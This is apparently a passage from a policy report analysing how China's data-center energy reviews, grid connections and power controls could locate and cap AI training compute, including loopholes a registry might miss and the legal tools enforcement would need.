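The totals would be higher if a developer trained with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, or trained for longer than 90 days. Parshall allows about two years, reasoning that a longer run would be overtaken by one started later with better chips and methods. In two years, an exempt site doing 8-bit training could reach about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 times the figure in the table.

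The amount of computing exempt under the 1,000 tce line also depends on the chips, and it grows as chips improve. B200s do about 60% more computing than H100s with the same electricity, and Parshall finds that one of Nvidia's liquid-cooled servers needs only about half as much power as an H100 server for the same work. The exempt amount is smaller with Huawei's chips. Satellite-based estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus imply about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a site full of Huawei chips at that line would match only about 370 H100s.

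DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A site for these chips would draw about 3.4 MW and use 3,700 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year. A county office would review such a site in Inner Mongolia.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026), and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 47 days' work for 2,048 H800s at 40% utilization. With 2024's chips, a run of this size needed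 a county-sized site. A site full of B200s that stays just below the 1,000 tce line needs no review and could do the same work in about 108 days.

Larger runs are now common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from its scores, used about 10,500 GB300s for around four weeks. If a GB300 needs at least as much power as a B200, these stages would need sites of about 14 MW and 25 MW, both large enough for regional review in Inner Mongolia. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models. A site that averaged a full gigawatt would use almost 1.1 million tce a year, over a thousand times the exemption limit.

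Whether the small sites matter therefore depends on where Beijing set a cap on training runs. The strictest of the proposed agreements listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty on superintelligence, would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 550 H100s could exceed that limit in under two months. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. Reaching that in 90 days would take about 325,000 H100s and 550 MW, far more than any exemption for small projects could cover. Beijing could enforce the higher limit while ignoring most small sites, but the lower one would require it to inspect sites that the energy rules treat as trivial.

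### Declarations and exemptions

A project under 1,000 tce still leaves a record. Inner Mongolia's rules require a declaration form listing the planned use of each type of energy and the main equipment with its efficiency. Shaanxi's rules require a similar statement with the signature and identity number of the company's legal representative. The developer uploads it to the provincial approval platform, and officials are supposed to check the energy figures there regularly.

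The rules do not require anyone to appraise the declaration, and they do not clearly require an acceptance check of the finished site, so a developer could understate a cluster's size without an outside expert ever reading the form. A developer can truthfully use the form for up to 550 H100s or about 390 B200s. A site of that size should also appear in MIIT's platform registration, which has a threshold equivalent to about 180 H100s, and the grid company would have the site's meter readings. Using the form is legal and routine, so it is not a sign of concealment.

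The exemption for state secrets has no size limit. Under Inner Mongolia's rules, a secret project needs no individual review, declaration form or entry on the approval platform. Only a body with the legal power to classify information can decide that a project is secret, so an ordinary company could not exempt its own cluster. The exemption would mostly matter for military and government computing, or for a company working closely with either.

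A secret cluster would still need electricity, which the grid company would have to supply unless the cluster had its own power plant. Satellites could also see a large building and its cooling equipment. Public evidence of specific cases is unlikely, since officials would classify that evidence too.

Both provinces also exempt industries whose energy use is simple and offers little room for savings. Shaanxi's form refers to a national list from 2017. Projects in those industries skip the individual review at any size, so a cluster would skip it too if its developer wrongly filed it under one of them. The developer would still have to declare the cluster's energy use, and an official who sorted the declarations by size could spot an unusually large one.

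In industrial parks that have passed their own energy review, Inner Mongolia accepts signed commitments for projects under 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce). A project under that limit could run up to 5,500 H100s, or B200s with the computing power of about 8,900 H100s, which is easily enough for a cluster the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The review office would have the commitment but no independent appraisal of the project.

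The rules narrow this gap by requiring an acceptance check of what the developer promised. The park also has its own energy and carbon targets, so its managers have a reason to notice a tenant that uses several megawatts more than expected. The published rules do not show how many data centers use this option.

Shaanxi also lets the authorities in its free-trade zone approve projects that would otherwise go to the province, except those in high-energy, high-emission industries. If a data center is outside those industries, the zone's office could hold the file on a cluster of 10,000 H100s or more, and an official searching only the province's reviews would miss it.

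Shaanxi also gives lower offices some leeway. If an appraisal raises a project's energy estimate to no more than 10% above an office's limit, that office can still approve the project and send a copy to the office above it. A city could therefore approve about 6,100 H100s instead of 5,500. The province would then have a record of the project but might not include it in its own statistics.

### Accelerators in existing halls

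Existing data halls are probably a bigger problem for a registry than small new sites. A company that replaces web servers with accelerators may not need a new building or more grid capacity. Whether the replacement needs a review can depend on how officials count the hall's energy use.

Officials in Inner Mongolia and Shaanxi count only the increase in energy use when a renovation or upgrade leaves the site, main production process and equipment unchanged, and they count the total for other projects. Suppose the owner of a hall that draws 10 MW replaces its web servers with about 6,000 H100s that draw the same amount. If officials count the total, the project comes to 10,800 tce and goes to the regional office. If they count only the increase, it comes to zero and the owner at most fills in a short declaration.

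The first reading fits the text better because replacing the servers changes the hall's main equipment. The second reading could apply if an owner keeps the old servers and adds accelerators to empty racks. Each addition of up to 550 H100s would then fall below the threshold for individual review.

Shaanxi's rule on purchase-only projects closes part of the gap. But when a tenant moves its machines into a hall with spare capacity, the tenant and the local review office may each consider the move routine.

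The hall's power supply and cooling limit the size of a cluster that could appear this way. If the hall was partly empty, the grid company's meter would show the increase in power use. If accelerators replaced web servers at the same power, total use might not change, though a steadier daily pattern could be a clue. Accelerators also need more cooling per rack, so the owner might have to install equipment that inspectors could see.

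The operator's capacity report should show the change most directly, if it is truthful. A tenant with smuggled chips would have reason to leave them out, even if its landlord reported the electricity use correctly.

Conversions like this are legal, and Beijing's city government encourages them at large old data centers. Much less public information exists about AI companies that converted a hall without a required review.

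### Split projects and early construction

Both provinces require developers to promise that they have not split or merged projects to avoid a review. A 10,000-card cluster at about 18,000 tce would have to be split into 19 projects for each to stay below 1,000 tce, but splitting it in two would move its review from the regional office to a prefecture. Nineteen declarations at a single address would look odd, but two might pass for ordinary phases.

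Splitting a project into phases changes the energy files more than the physical site. The phases would probably share a substation, and satellite images would show one campus. The grid application, addresses and company registration numbers could also link the files, though a developer might use a separate subsidiary for each phase.

Both provinces let each local office review its own part of a "bundled" project that covers more than one city or prefecture. A company that built five data centers as one investment could therefore legally have five files in five offices, and a registry would need to link them.

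Public notices rarely give the reason a campus has several files, so it is hard to tell how often developers split projects deliberately. Provincial rules penalize splitting, and Gansu also made data center developers promise not to do it, so officials evidently take the risk seriously.

If a developer builds before getting approval, the registry could miss a cluster of any size, though usually only for a while. Developers in China routinely finish 100 MW sites in under a year, so a cluster could be running before the energy office had any file on it. Even then, a private developer would normally have filed earlier on the approval platform, and a large site would need a grid connection.

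If officials discover the site and the developer fixes the problems, the certificate officials then issue should bring the site back into the records. Beijing's spot checks in late 2025 would not have found such a site, because they covered only projects officials already knew about.

### Loads filed under another industry

A cluster inside a factory is harder to find if both use the same electricity account. Parshall assumes an operator would want a host with at least five times the cluster's load, so that the extra power would not stand out. For 2,048 H100s, that means a host drawing over 16 MW on average. He estimates the United States has fewer than a thousand suitable sites. China probably has more, since it has much more heavy industry.

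The number of industrial sites that could mask a cluster's power use falls quickly as the cluster grows. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 MW and that only around fifty US industrial sites use enough power to mask that. Most are refineries, steel mills, smelters, chemical plants and chip factories, which already have a lot of official paperwork.

China's energy reviews have little to do with AI, but they can provide a check on clusters that share a factory's meter. Under Inner Mongolia's rules, officials must order a correction if a factory's energy use per unit of product exceeds the approved level by 10%. A smelter that shared its meter with a cluster would appear to use more electricity per tonne of metal. If a factory ran entirely on electricity and was approved for an average of 100 MW, about 6,000 H100s would bring it to the limit. A factory more efficient than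 its approval required would have room for more.

This check works only if the factory reports its output correctly and someone compares the figures. If the numbers looked normal, officials would need an inspection or a tip. Parshall calculates that about 330 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding one 2,048-chip cluster at a US industrial host within two years, assuming inspectors recognize it when they visit. The number of inspections needed in China would depend on how many industrial hosts it has.

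Hidden electrical loads are well documented, but the best-known cases do not involve AI. Bitcoin miners in Inner Mongolia posed as data centers, and other miners used power at Chinese universities and state companies. Parshall reports that by the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia, Canada, were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at as many as 4,000 sites. The local utility found many of these sites by comparing the power sent down each line with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

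That method finds stolen power, but a cluster behind a factory's meter can run on power the factory pays for, so the amount delivered matches the amount billed. A mislabeled cluster with its own electricity account would be easier to find because few ordinary businesses use several megawatts at a nearly constant rate.

### Training spread over several sites

A developer can also train one model at several data centers, and may have good reasons unrelated to avoiding regulation. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* suggests that companies could build near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare and run the sites as one cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that several leading models had already been trained across data centers. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that,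 by November 2026, power and cooling limits were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond single data centers.

Chinese companies have tested training across data centers over dedicated fiber. Lei, Xu and colleagues trained models on 1,024 GPUs in two data centers 120 km apart and lost only 3% of performance to the distance (*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, 2026). China Telecom trained a 177-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs over a 500 km fiber loop between Tianjin and Beijing, at 97% to 99% of the speed of a single data center (Developing Telecoms, *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*).

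These results depend on fast, reliable connections. The link in the 500 km test carried 3.2 terabits a second. Developing Telecoms reports that, in tests of the technology, the failure of one 800-gigabit channel could cut computing efficiency by over 40%, and an interruption of more than a tenth of a second could stop training.

China is also building a national network for such work. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* describes an optical network linking computing centers in 40 cities. The project's director, who is not a neutral source, says it achieves 98% of a single center's efficiency.

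Sites that train together this way need dedicated fiber, a rare kind of connection that a state-owned telecom company would usually supply in China. The company's contracts could help a registry by showing that two modest data centers were parts of one training cluster.

Another approach, called DiLoCo, needs much less bandwidth. In normal training, the chips exchange updates after every batch of data. With DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the overall change. The system averages the changes and updates every copy. Epoch AI reports that waiting up to 500 steps between exchanges reduced the bandwidth needed 500-fold with only a small loss in performance.

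Spreading the work over more sites takes more computing to reach the same quality. Epoch AI estimates that eight sites need about 1.5 times as much, and a simple extrapolation gives six times for 10,000 sites. At 1.5 times, matching a single cluster of 10,000 H100s would take eight sites of about 1,900 H100s each, and each site would use around 3,400 tce a year. In Inner Mongolia, the work of one cluster with a regional file would be spread over eight sites with county files.

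More recent research suggests the penalty could be smaller. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team split training among eight groups of chips that did not have to wait for each other. Models with up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as normally trained ones, and training them used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Many businesses have connections that fast, so telecom contracts would be much weaker evidence of this kind of training.

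These models are small, however. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in the Google experiments took about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The largest internet-based run as of March 2026, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's compute. The model scored 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, but did worse than LLaMA on several tests of common sense.

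Other attempts have gone less well. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers. Communication added only 6% to the work, but the model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained at a single site.

Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will match the leading companies this decade, mainly because they will struggle to gather enough chips. A large company or a government with many data centers would not have that problem and could link its sites with fast private connections, so the volunteer projects are a poor guide to what it could achieve.

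Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread out than pretraining. For every chip updating the model described in *Beam Model Technical Report*, about four to five others were running it to generate practice attempts. Those generating attempts can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they do not need to be on the same fast network. Epoch AI cites a 2025 project that coordinated over 800 machines this way. From the outside, a site generating practice attempts would look much like one answering customers' questions.

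Spreading a run over very small sites also creates more chances to find it. In Parshall's US model, 10²⁶ operations over two years would take about 130 hidden sites with 16 H100s each. Even with 235,000 possible hosts, inspectors would need fewer than 3,000 random visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site. The operator would also need landlords, electricians and technicians in many places, any of whom might reveal the run.

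A registry could handle lawful distributed training by recording which sites work together. The draft treaty counts separately housed chips as one cluster if a network lets them share a workload. China's energy reviews have no such rule, so eight sites training one model count as separate projects.

### Who cannot see the cluster

The county that reviewed a cluster the size of the one used to train DeepSeek-V3 would know its address and planned power use. Officials in Beijing might know nothing about it until they asked for the file, but they could order local offices to send their files.

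Hiding a cluster from a province is easier if local officials help. Counties and cities compete for data centers, and officials who want the investment have little reason to question a low energy estimate. Inner Mongolia can suspend or change the review powers of local offices that do poor work, but it would first have to notice the poor work, perhaps by comparing local approvals with the grid company's readings.

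Foreign governments would miss many sites that nobody had tried to hide, and these could include lawful sites with complete county files. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10,000-H100 site usually needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a modest building. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s resemble those at hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The largest site missed in the satellite study behind their estimates drew 3.2 MW, almost as much as DeepSeek-V3's cluster would have needed.

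Some part of the state would know about a secret government cluster, so the cluster need not defeat a domestic cap, but it could defeat an international one. A company hiding a cluster from Beijing would have to worry about its own employees reporting it. Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblower programs depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, while staff interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected. They also discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, which would be essential if the state were hiding the cluster.

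## Using approvals and power supply to cap computing

Officials who knew where the large training clusters were could cap computing by stopping companies from building new sites or by limiting the machines that companies already run. Chinese energy rules give officials much more power over new construction than over existing machines, because officials usually have no grounds to punish a company that has followed its approval.

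A freeze on new approvals would still leave a lot of room for growth. Developers have two years after approval to start construction and can finish a 100 MW site in under a year, so a project approved the day before a freeze could open almost three years later.

Existing halls also have space. MIIT said 71.4% of racks had equipment in them in mid-2026, according to CCTV. If that applies to the 13.73 million standard racks counted at the end of 2025, about 3.9 million were empty. In theory, they could power 7 million H100s, while China's total AI capacity in September 2026 was equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s. Many of the empty racks are probably in old halls that could not cool accelerators, but companies might well run out of chips before they ran out of space.

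### What officials can do

| Measure | Legal basis | Who acts | Speed | Sites affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an energy review | Energy Conservation Law, Order 31 and provincial rules | Energy offices from county to province; NDRC for the largest projects in key fields | Weeks | New sites and expansions |
| Suspend reviews in an area | Provincial rules tied to energy and carbon targets | Provincial energy office | Immediate for new applications | New projects in every industry |
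| Withhold grid capacity | Electric Power Law, with a state rule that allows refusal | Grid companies, on official instructions | Immediate for unconnected sites | Sites that need a new or larger connection |
| Order a site to stop | Energy Conservation Law and provincial rules | Local energy office; local government for closures | Days, or months if the owner gets time to fix the problem | Mainly sites that broke a rule |
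| Cut the power | Electric Power Law and rules for power shortages | Local governments and grid companies | Minutes to days | Any site that depends on the grid |

Inner Mongolia's rules do not require reviewers to consider what the computing is for, so a reviewer would have no obvious ground for refusing an efficient, well-documented training site. But projects must also comply with official policies and management requirements, and that wording is broad enough that the NDRC could probably create such a ground by issuing a policy on AI sites.

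The region can also stop accepting, for as long as it chooses, review applications from a prefecture that falls far behind on its energy and carbon targets. This would block chemical plants as well as data centers, and an AI site's developer could apply in a neighboring prefecture instead.

Regional targets are also becoming less suited to capping computing as Beijing shifts its focus from energy to carbon. *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), the yearly report to the legislature by the NDRC (国家发展改革委), describes work on controls for total emissions and on trial carbon budgets. If a data center got 80% of its electricity from wind and solar, only the other 20% would count against a carbon budget, though its accelerators would do the same work as on coal power.

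Grid companies could refuse to connect a site or give it less capacity than its operator requested. The Electric Power Law requires them to serve customers in their area unless state rules allow a refusal, so they would need an official instruction. Xinjiang's draft rules include such an instruction for projects that have failed or skipped their energy review. Limiting grid connections works well against a new campus that needs its own substation, but it can't stop a tenant from moving accelerators into a hall with spare capacity.

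Officials can issue stop orders and correction deadlines to operating sites, but only to those that lack an approval or break its terms. They have no grounds to use either measure against a cluster that stays within its approval, however large the models it trains.

The Administrative Licensing Law lets the government withdraw a valid approval in the public interest, but requires it to compensate the owner for losses. For a data center with 10,000 H100s, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, compensation could reach hundreds of millions of dollars if the owner could not use the chips elsewhere.

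Cutting the power is the fastest measure. The Electric Power Law requires grid companies to keep supplying customers while the system is running normally, except for maintenance, lawful power limits and illegal electricity use. Local governments also plan which customers will lose power first in a shortage. Using these rules to cut off a law-abiding data center when there was no shortage would stretch them. The work-safety law lets officials have power cut to a dangerous site that ignores an order to stop, normally with 24 hours' notice. Inner Mongolia's energy-review rules have no such clause, and a compute cap would probably need one.

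A data center could run on its backup generators for a while after its grid power was cut. But a 17 MW cluster would burn roughly 100,000 liters of diesel a day, and the tanker trucks delivering it would be easy to spot.

None of these measures separates training from serving users or from ordinary cloud work. If officials told a mixed site to halve its load, the operator would choose what to switch off and might keep training while stopping the cloud servers. Cutting power to the whole building would stop the training run along with every other customer's work. Repeated short power cuts would only slow a run, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can restart from the latest. A site with power five days a week could finish a 90-day run in about 126 days.

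### How much computing a power cap allows

Suppose Beijing limited each training site to an average of 100 MW. The computing this allows is:

permitted compute = power × chip efficiency × utilization ÷ PUE

Chip efficiency here means operations per second per watt, counting the power used by the chip's share of the server and network. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is about 0.7 trillion operations per second per watt. With a PUE of 1.2, a 100 MW site could power about 60,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they could do 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and complete a training run of about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

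A fixed power limit allows more computing as chips become more efficient. If efficiency rises 40% a year, the same 100 MW allows about 2.7 times as much computing after three years (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4).

Judging by recent chips, 40% a year is a reasonable middle estimate for growth in computing per watt. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and the B200 two years later. Based on server ratings, B200s do about 60% more work for the same power, a gain of 26% a year. Parshall finds that one of Nvidia's liquid-cooled servers needs half as much power as an H100 server for the same work, which implies about 41% a year. Scher and Thiergart use 60%.

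| Efficiency gain per year | Computing at a fixed 100 MW after three years | Largest 90-day run | Power limit that would keep computing constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.0 times | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 50 MW |
| 40% | 2.7 times | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 36 MW |
| 60% | 4.1 times | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 24 MW |

At 40% a year, officials would have to cut the limit by 29% every year, to 71, 51 and then 36 MW. This would be unfair to owners who kept their old chips. A company still running its original H100s would have to switch off almost two-thirds of them by the third year, even though its computing power had not grown. Officials could avoid this by setting the limit in H100-equivalents and converting it to megawatts separately for each chip model. But they would then need to know each site's chip models, which energy records often do not list.

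Operators could also do more computing without buying new chips. Lowering PUE from 1.34 to 1.2 frees enough power for 12% more computing. Raising utilization from 40% to 50% adds 25%, and training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers can double the speed. Together these changes would multiply computing by about 2.8, the same gain as three years of chip improvements.

Beijing would need its own estimate of efficiency, because many Chinese sites use Huawei chips. The satellite-based figures for Huawei's Horinger campus imply about a third less computing per watt than H100s provide. If such a site later switched to B200s, its computing power would rise about 2.4-fold at the same electricity use. A change in US export rules or Chinese import policy could therefore weaken a power cap much faster than normal chip progress would.

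A cap on the whole sector would be looser still. Suppose Beijing froze computing centers' electricity use at its 2025 level of 170 billion kilowatt-hours, and accelerators' share of that electricity then rose from about a fifth to two-fifths as companies retired ordinary servers. If efficiency also improved by 40% a year, AI computing could grow about 5.5-fold in three years.

### The power rationing of 2021

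The closest precedent for a power cap comes from 2021, when local governments across China cut electricity to factories. The five-year plan required energy use per unit of GDP to fall 13.5% by 2025. In August 2021 the NDRC published a traffic-light ranking of the provinces and rated nine red because their energy use per unit of GDP had risen in the first half of the year. For the rest of the year, the NDRC suspended reviews of new high-energy projects in the areas where energy use per unit of GDP had risen, except for major projects in national plans.

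Local governments then rushed to meet their targets. Yunnan told cement makers to cut September output by more than 80% from the month before. Some factories in Guangdong could run only a few days a week.

Energy targets were only part of the cause. Coal had become expensive and the government limited what power stations could charge, so many lost money on every kilowatt-hour. In late September the northeastern provinces cut power to homes as well as factories, mainly because there wasn't enough electricity. The two causes are hard to separate in the national figures, so the episode probably makes targets look more effective than they would be alone.

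It still shows that Beijing can get local officials to restrict electricity within weeks when it publicly ranks them on a number it can check. The officials did so crudely, often after letting energy use grow for months.

Beijing also backed down when the economic damage grew. Manufacturing activity shrank in September for the first time since February 2020. In October the NDRC let coal power prices rise by up to 20% and pushed mines to produce more. In December the leadership decided to stop counting new renewable energy toward the limits on total energy use.

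Similar pressure today would probably fall on other industries before AI. A 10,000-card cluster draws about 17 MW, while a large aluminum smelter can draw several hundred, so an official who urgently needed to save energy would save much more by curbing the smelter. Major AI centers might also qualify for an exemption like the one in 2021, since the 2024 action plan already directs local governments to speed up reviews of such centers. To restrain AI, Beijing would need a limit specifically for data centers.

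### The reports of July 2026

In July 2026 it briefly looked as if Beijing might be introducing something like this. On July 8, the research firm Trivium China reported rumors that the NDRC, MIIT and other regulators had circulated guidance on local data center building, in *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026). Three days later, Trivium China (2026) gave the supposed terms:

- Local governments could not build projects that cost under 300 million yuan (about $44 million), with fewer than 1,000 racks and less than 2,500 kilowatts of power.
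- Larger projects would need approval in advance.
- Ultra-large projects could go only in designated areas, under central oversight.

The numbers are consistent with official practice, since 1,000 standard racks at 2.5 kilowatts each come to 2,500 kilowatts. But Trivium China presented the guidance as rumor, and neither agency appears to have published or confirmed it.

Officials' public statements that month pointed toward expansion. According to CCTV's report on MIIT's July 20 press conference, a spokesperson's plans for the sector included using existing capacity better and making access easier for small companies, but no limits on building. On July 31 the NDRC cited an estimate that the computing network would attract about 4 trillion yuan (roughly $590 billion) in new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to 央视新闻's *发改委连续3场发布会回应算力发展 传递全链条协同信号* (2026). The NDRC also announced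 that China's first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators was in operation.

Construction also continued. Dongguan announced its Shatian computing park that same month, although a site outside the designated zone seems to break the rumored rule on ultra-large projects. National AI capacity grew 19% between the end of June and the end of September. In November, data centers were replacing potato farms around Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026).

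The rumor could still be true, because most of the capacity that opened by September was probably under construction before July, and a ban on small local projects would barely affect the national total. If the guidance is real, it seems intended to prevent waste. It would stop the smallest projects and send the largest ones to designated areas, whereas a training cap would restrict the largest ones first. The requirement for advance approval would still help a registry, because central officials could learn about sites that are now on file only with a county or city.

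The rumor also resembles earlier measures. In late 2021, Beijing told local governments to stop the disorderly construction of data centers, according to World Construction Network. Table.Media reported in July 2025 that central planners wanted to limit growth after officials had licensed at least 7,000 data centers. BTW Media describes an NDRC data center review that set utilization thresholds and banned local governments from small projects. It also reports more than 100 cancellations in 18 months, which it attributes to weak demand rather than officials stopping the projects.

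China's AI capacity nevertheless grew by a factor of 2.8 in the year to June 2026. Beijing seems able to discourage wasteful local projects while total capacity grows quickly, but there is no sign so far that it has tried to limit the total.

A reported order on foreign chips came closer to controlling hardware. TechInformed, citing Reuters, described guidance that data center projects with any state funding should use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. The Reuters story, carried by LexisNexis, did not identify the agency responsible, and its sources did not know whether the order applied nationwide.

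If the account is accurate, officials were willing to intervene in half-built projects and to distinguish between chip models. A megawatt limit can't make that distinction. Government funding gave officials influence over these projects that they would lack over a company that paid for its own cluster.

### Whether local officials would enforce a cap

Beijing controls much of what a data center needs through the energy-review rules, the state-owned grid companies and central quotas for turning farmland into building land. China Policy notes that Order 31 also includes a mechanism for changing who reviews projects. The NDRC could use it to take over the reviews of all large AI sites from local offices.

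The Chinese government already restrains some heavy industries. The NDRC's 2026 report describes controls on crude steel output and strict limits on capacity in alumina and copper smelting. These industries are easier to limit than computing because officials can measure output in tonnes without needing to know how buyers will use it.

Local governments would still have to do much of the enforcement, including issuing stop orders and closing facilities. Officials might therefore have to shut down a data center they had spent years trying to attract.

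Local governments would have strong reasons not to cap computing. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) reports that Guizhou keeps expanding its data centers despite high local debt, and that residents see better jobs and infrastructure. In Inner Mongolia's hub, electricity use by computing grew an average of 66.5% a year over three years, according to a National Energy Administration report summarized in People's Daily. National leaders encourage this growth. In May 2026, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang visited data centers in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia to check progress on the national computing network, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026).

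Local resistance to a cap might be weaker once a data center is running. Researchers cited by The Straits Times say the centers bring limited economic benefits. Closing one would put far fewer people out of work than closing a steel mill, though the government might still be repaying loans for roads and power lines.

Officials judged on building capacity have good reason to report it today, and might even exaggerate it. Under a training cap, they could keep reporting the buildings but describe any training there as cloud services or inference. They would probably stop a favored company's training run only if Beijing punished them for allowing it.

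The 2021 power rationing suggests that pressure on local officials can work, because they responded quickly when their energy results became a political problem. But the NDRC could check those results against electricity data from the grid companies. It has no comparable data on AI training, so it would need inspectors independent of local governments. Without them, much training could continue despite a cap, as a large share of bitcoin mining seems to have continued despite the ban.

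### What a training cap would need

The law would first have to define a training run. A limit of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would need rules on whether to count reinforcement learning, later updates to a finished model and work spread over several sites. The law would also have to hold the AI developer responsible, even when another company owns the site.

MIIT or the NDRC could not do all of this with a ministry order. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, ministries cannot create new permits, which generally require a national law or a State Council regulation or decision. Ministry rules also generally cannot set fines above 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), a negligible amount for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips. A permit for large training runs, with penalties big enough to matter, would therefore need action from the State Council or the legislature.

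Officials would also need to know who was using each cluster and for what. Koopmanschap and Barten list methods from existing proposals, including identity checks on customers who rent computing power, official permission before a training run starts, on-site inspectors and rerunning part of the declared work. If officials could not verify what some chips were doing, they would switch those chips off and keep checking that they stayed off. They would shut down the whole site only as a last resort.

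China could carry out the shutdown through the grid companies it already owns. For the other parts of a cap, it would need to extend customer-level reporting like Xiamen's to private clusters and have inspectors who could tell training from inference.

A cap would require a decision by China's top leaders, because the agencies that would run it now have orders to expand computing. The current target is 9,800 EFLOPS of AI capacity by 2030, almost four times the total in September 2026. Leaders could keep that target and limit only the largest training runs, leaving the rest for inference and smaller models. They would then need records of users and workloads, because power limits alone would restrict permitted work as much as the training they wanted to stop.
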